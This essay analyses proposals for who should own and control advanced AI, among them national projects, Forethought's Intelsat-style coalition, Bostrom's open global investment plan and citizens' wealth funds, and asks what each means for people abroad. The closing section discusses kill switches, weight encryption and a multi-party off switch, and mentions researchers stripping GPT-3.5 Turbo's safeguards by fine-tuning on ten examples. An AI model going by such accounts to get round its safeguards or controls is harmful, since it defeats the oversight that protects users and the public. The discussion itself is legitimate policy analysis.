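Since 2024, researchers, companies and official advisers have drawn up plans for who should build and own the most advanced AI. Some would give foreigners votes or shares, while others would leave them dependent on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI.

### What a government owes people abroad

One can argue for putting citizens first without assuming that they matter more than foreigners. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the philosopher Robert Goodin starts from duties that everybody owes to everybody. If each of us tried to help the whole world, we would do it badly, so it is better to make particular people responsible for particular others, as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. On Goodin's account, states divide up the world's population in the same way, and each government looks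 after its own citizens as its share of the general duty.

Goodin accepts that this defence holds only while states can protect the people assigned to them. When a doctor falls ill, her colleagues must treat her patients. Likewise, when a state cannot protect someone, other states become responsible for her. If two or three governments control every frontier model and people are told to rely on their own government, most of the world will have nobody to rely on.

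David Miller, in *On Nationality* (1995), thinks that belonging to the same nation creates duties by itself, much as friendship does. The main objection, which Samuel Scheffler has set out, is that this is unfair because members of a rich group already benefit from one another, and their loyalty then becomes a reason to leave poorer outsiders with even less. Miller can answer that people who could never favour anyone would have no real communities, and he accepts that nations must respect the basic rights of people elsewhere. His answer is a good reason for Americans to pay for each other's pensions, but a weaker one for refusing a foreigner a copy of an AI model when the copy costs Americans almost nothing.

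Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that a state must justify unequal chances in life to its citizens because it forces them to obey and claims to act in their name. In his view, it owes foreigners only humanitarian help, such as relief from starvation. Critics such as A. J. Julius replied that a ruler could then escape the demands of justice by coercing people without claiming to speak for them. The American order of June 2026 is a good example, since it determined what people in every country could use without claiming to act on their behalf.

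Goodin, Miller and Nagel all hold that a government has some duties to foreigners, so none of them defends a welfare weight of zero. Peter Singer asks for much more. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) argues that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Most people would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond, and Singer saw no reason why distance or nationality should change that.

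The usual objection to Singer is that there is always another child to save, so we would have to keep giving until we were nearly as poor as the people we helped. A government can also object that it is spending its citizens' money. Both objections have force when a government is asked to share computing capacity, which is limited, but much less when it has already paid for a model that it could safely copy.

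Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in 1974. A woman's choice among four suitors deeply affects all of them, but they don't get a vote. Perhaps the principle should cover only collective decisions, but Goodin found a problem even there in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Goodin concludes that everyone whom any option might affect should have a vote, which on many questions means nearly everybody in the world. Since this would require something like a world government, he also considers substitutes, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

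### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work. He wanted Britain and other close allies to help build it, in an arrangement modelled on the Quebec Agreement. Under his plan, a wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, would get its peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects, as countries did when they accepted reactors under Atoms for Peace. Foreigners could gain a lot, but Washington would probably decide who qualified.

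In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a national AI project its top recommendation. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI orders its highest priority rating, which would put them ahead of other customers' orders, as happened with American vaccine orders in 2021. The recommendation was meant to help the US beat China and offered foreigners nothing.

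Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but suggests ways to make one safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Officials would also plan from the start for what to do if the project succeeded, and look for a peaceful way to use their advantage that left adversaries their sovereignty. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and thinks it may prove impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

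These safeguards would protect foreigners from an accident and perhaps from conquest, but would not give them a seat on the board or a claim to the product. Because foreigners would not be members of the project, they could not withdraw from it. At most, their governments could refuse to supply it. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips, so a few countries have real bargaining power, but most have none.

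### A coalition with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a much more detailed plan for sharing control. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers it as work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that allocated votes according to investment. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later.

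The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would belong to countries in "good standing", meaning those that have not attacked a member or tried to train a very large model (more than 10^27 calculations) without permission. Besides their share of the profits, these countries would get cheap but restricted access to models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

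Malawi would qualify for all this without doing anything. But a country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade. If a government launched cyberattacks on a member, a nurse in that government's country would lose her diagnostic model, even though she could not have prevented the attacks.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to publish its weights, which values to train into it, and whether a country is in good standing.

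How far this would restrain the United States depends on a detail of the voting rules. Companies could own shares but not vote, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so the 10% for countries in good standing apparently carries no votes either. Suppose that companies bought the whole 23%. Only the founders' 67% would then carry votes:

- If the other shares still count towards the total, the United States needs almost every other founder to reach two-thirds, and nearly any one of them can block a major decision.
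- If only voting shares count, the United States has 52/67 of the vote, or 78%, and needs just five other founders to agree.

The draft treaty also omits the requirement that founders agree. Without that requirement, the United States could decide everything alone under the second way of counting.

Forethought thinks an international project would restrain any single country better than an American project would, and would be more likely to include a formal agreement to share benefits. It would also be slower and more bureaucratic, and secrets might be harder to keep. The plan describes its short list of founders as "unjust to most of the world's population" but perhaps the only feasible kind. The United States would gain money, foreign talent and priority access to chips by joining, and its partners could threaten to withhold supplies if it refused.

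Members would find it hard to leave. The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal, and a country that left and trained a large model of its own would be shut out of AI trade. The terms would be provisional, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's permanent agreement gave the smaller members better terms than its interim agreement had. But Intelsat needed their traffic in order to be useful, whereas a United States that already had AGI might need its partners less.

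### Shares for anyone who can buy them

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes relying more on the stock market than on a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere would be free to buy shares in them. Even rivals such as China could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

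The companies' boards and shareholders would make decisions within the host's rules. Some shares could carry more votes than others. In one example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted common safety rules.

Bostrom defends the fairness of this by comparing it with a project owned only by Americans, which would leave out most of the world's people and 74% of its economy. He calculates that ownership of such a project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, compared with roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership.

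Both numbers are close to the maximum of 1, and the comparison doesn't show who is left out. National ownership gives a stake to a poor American but not to a rich German, and worldwide shareholding does roughly the reverse. The nurse in Malawi gets nothing under either system unless somebody buys shares for her. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organizations could buy them, and admits that people in poorer countries would have very little influence.

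A shareholder can leave by selling, as long as the host government keeps its promises. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful American and foreign investors would resist any attempt to seize the companies. He also notes that the host government taxes the profits first, which gives other countries a reason to prefer something like Intelsat.

The existing arrangement partly resembles this plan. Anthropic (2026) lists GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, as an investor, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. But owning shares does not guarantee access to the company's models. Singapore's investment did not exempt Singaporeans from the June order.

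### Dividends for citizens

Public wealth funds would share the profits of AI without changing who builds it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes such a fund, among other ideas that the company calls "early and exploratory". In the main passage, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund gives "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth and may pay its returns directly to citizens. The passage names no foreign beneficiaries. According to The Decoder, the paper also argues that access to AI is as basic to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity, which would be just as true for people abroad.

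In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke estimate that the earlier plan, in which leading AI companies give the government 5% of their shares, would raise about $800 billion. They think this is far too little, because the United States also has to pay for its debts and pensions. If Americans agree, foreigners will probably receive little of the money.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, points to Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue. Even this dividend excludes some foreign residents. An Indian engineer who moved to Alaska on a work visa could not claim it, although a colleague with a green card could.

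Kalash wants the state to hold its shares passively, with capped votes or none, through a body separate from the ministries that regulate and buy AI. Otherwise the government might be lenient with a company it partly owned. A stake would also give the government some of what foreigners paid the company, which increases the return *R* in the earlier inequality and gives officials a reason not to cut them off. But the government would also gain from charging them more. Norway, the most generous aid donor, sold gas to the rest of Europe at record prices in 2022 and put the profits into its own fund.

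Both kinds of stake have been publicly discussed. President Trump said "I might" when asked whether the US government would invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Kalash mentions reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which the Indian government has supported with public money.

A company can also set up its own fund, which need not favour citizens. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to such a fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* puts the first 5% at $75 billion to $100 billion, based on valuations investors were then discussing.

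Anthropic says its public benefit fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations". It does not name these populations, but its main example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the company has not yet published rules on eligibility. Elon Musk was clearer about nationality, or at least residence, when he promised a SpaceX share to "every kid in America".

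### Dividing $100 billion

Suppose that an AGI project makes a profit of $100 billion in one year, after paying all its costs, and distributes all of it. We can work out roughly who would get the money under three of these arrangements, with some simplifying assumptions:

- **Citizens' fund.** The US government owns the whole project and pays the profit to about 320 million citizens.
- **Intelsat-style shares.** Ownership follows Forethought's plan. About 180 countries outside the founding group, with 7.3 billion people, are in good standing. Half of their 10% is divided equally between countries and half by population. Investors buy the 23% in proportion to their countries' economic output.
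- **Worldwide shareholding.** The United States takes 21% in corporate tax. Investors everywhere own the shares in proportion to their countries' output, and nobody taxes the dividends.

| | Citizens' fund | Intelsat-style shares | Worldwide shareholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States and Americans | $100 billion | $58 billion | $41.5 billion |
| Other countries and their people | $0 | $42 billion | $58.5 billion |
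| Malawi | $0 | about $45 million | about $8 million |
| Average per American citizen | $313 | $181 | $130 |
| Average per Malawian | $0 | about $2 | about 36 cents |

Worldwide shareholding sends the most money abroad, but the Intelsat-style plan gives Malawi over five times as much as worldwide shareholding does. Almost all of Malawi's $45 million comes from its share of the reserved 10%, which it gets without having to invest. Malawi also does well for its size because half of the reserve is divided equally between countries. If the profit recurred every year, it would replace a little over half of the American health funding that KFF expects Malawi to lose each year.

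The figures for worldwide shareholding probably overstate what foreigners would get. Foreigners now own roughly a fifth of American listed shares by value. If they owned a fifth of the AGI company, they would get about $16 billion, far less than under the Intelsat-style plan. The Malawian average is also misleading, because nearly all of Malawi's money would go to the few Malawians with brokerage accounts. Under the Intelsat-style plan it would go to the government, which might or might not spend it on clinics.

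Dividends may matter less to foreigners than access to cheap AI. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, while nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. An AGI monopoly would surely keep much more than 2%. Still, a Malawian could easily gain more from a cheap model that helps her nurse treat malaria than from a dividend of $2 a year. A plan that pays no dividends abroad but sells cheaply to everyone could therefore be better for her than one that pays dividends abroad but charges high prices.

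### A company or a state as principal

A company has a reason to serve any foreigner who can pay, and some who can't yet. In November 2025 OpenAI gave Indians a year's free use of a paid version of ChatGPT, presumably to win customers in a country of 1.4 billion people. Few companies would do the same for Malawi, where they would gain much less. A state can help people who will never be customers. It may want an ally or hope to stop an epidemic, or its voters may care about the people it helps. PEPFAR reached poor villagers for some mixture of these reasons.

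Both companies and governments can withdraw help from foreigners. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. No government order required either decision. A US president closed USAID, the government's foreign aid agency, with even less warning.

A company's charter may set a broader purpose. Anthropic's requires it to develop AI "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to corporate filings found by Willison (2026), and that includes foreigners on equal terms. A state's constitution rarely contains anything like this. But users cannot enforce the charter. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over a public benefit. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are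 enough if that is less than 2%. The nurse therefore could not bring such a case, though the government of Singapore could through its investment fund. Courts also leave directors wide discretion.

States can do foreigners more harm than companies can. A company may overcharge or manipulate its users, but it rarely profits from their defeat. A government may use AI to spy on the people of a country it regards as a rival, or to attack that country's power grid. But companies help governments do these things, and Bostrom points out that the US government closely controls arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin without owning them.

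People in middle-income countries are probably better off if a company controls the AI, because it wants them as customers. The poorest people have so far benefited more from states. But as long as a government can overrule the company, as the United States did in June, foreigners need both to agree to give them access. The company's independence still helps them a little, because it then has a reason to object when officials cut them off, and it has the money and lawyers to do so.

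### Which protections would last

The plans include several safeguards that could stop a powerful state from breaking its promises. These safeguards differ greatly in who could undo them and how much that party would lose by doing so.

| Device | Who could revoke it | Cost of revoking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes under a treaty | The leading state, by leaving or ignoring the treaty | Partners' money, staff and chip supplies, and perhaps a shutdown of its data centres |
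| Shares set aside for foreigners | The host state, or the board if the company owns the fund | Compensation and lost investment for a state, mainly reputation for a board |
| Computing capacity abroad | The host country, the operator, or gradually the state that controls chip exports | Loss of the capacity, which could be half the project's total |
| Limits trained into a model | Anyone who holds the weights and can retrain it | Small |
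| Open weights | Nobody, for copies that people already have | Nothing to stop publishing later models, except users and goodwill |

A treaty vote binds a country only while it stays in the treaty, and American presidents have withdrawn from several treaties without asking Congress, including the Open Skies agreement in 2020. Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. All the founders would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. But a data centre must decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building then might copy them.

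Bostrom describes an off switch that no country could use alone. Each partner regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and they keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With nine partners and a minimum of four messages, at least six partners must withhold their messages to stop the machines. If fewer partners could stop them, small partners would be better protected, but a few of them could also threaten a shutdown to get their way. Because the switch can only turn the machines off, it cannot make anyone serve a clinic in Malawi, though it may deter the United States from seizing the project.

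Foreigners who own shares have strong, long-established legal protection. In 1931 the US Supreme Court held that a Russian company could claim compensation for shipbuilding contracts that the American government had taken over. So foreigners' property in the United States has constitutional protection that their privacy abroad lacks. But the government can freeze foreign assets without formally taking them. In February 2022 President Biden froze $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York and kept half of it available for possible claims by American victims of terrorism. A government can also raise taxes on profits, which hurts foreign shareholders without singling them out.

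A company's own fund is easier to change. Anthropic describes its fund as a wholly owned company rather than an independent charity, so that it can give in different ways. Unless forthcoming rules prevent it, that flexibility also means the people who decided to help foreigners one year could decide against it the next.

Forethought would put half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States, and Bostrom mentions that a host country could seize data centres as a last resort if the US government broke its promises. This would give Germany or Japan a strong position. Without the model weights, though, the host would gain only the building and its chips, which need replacing after several years. Most poor countries would not host any data centres. A regional centre in Africa could help them, but somebody would have to pay for it, and its American operator would still have to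 obey American export controls.

The draft treaty would restrict the model's values so that it was not loyal to any one country or person, and would require models that nobody could realistically make unsafe. Limits trained into a model need no foreign court or army to enforce them, but nobody knows how to guarantee that they would survive changes by someone who holds the weights. In 2023 researchers removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used the company's ordinary retraining service and had no access to the weights. Newer safeguards are harder to remove, but a government with its own engineers would probably succeed, and foreigners could not inspect the result.

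Of these measures, only open weights cannot be taken back once a clinic has a copy, but the risk of misuse grows with the model's abilities. Under Forethought's plan, publishing weights would be a major decision that a coalition of wary founders could block. Foreigners are therefore likely to get permanent access to models that are a generation or two old, and only revocable access to the best ones.
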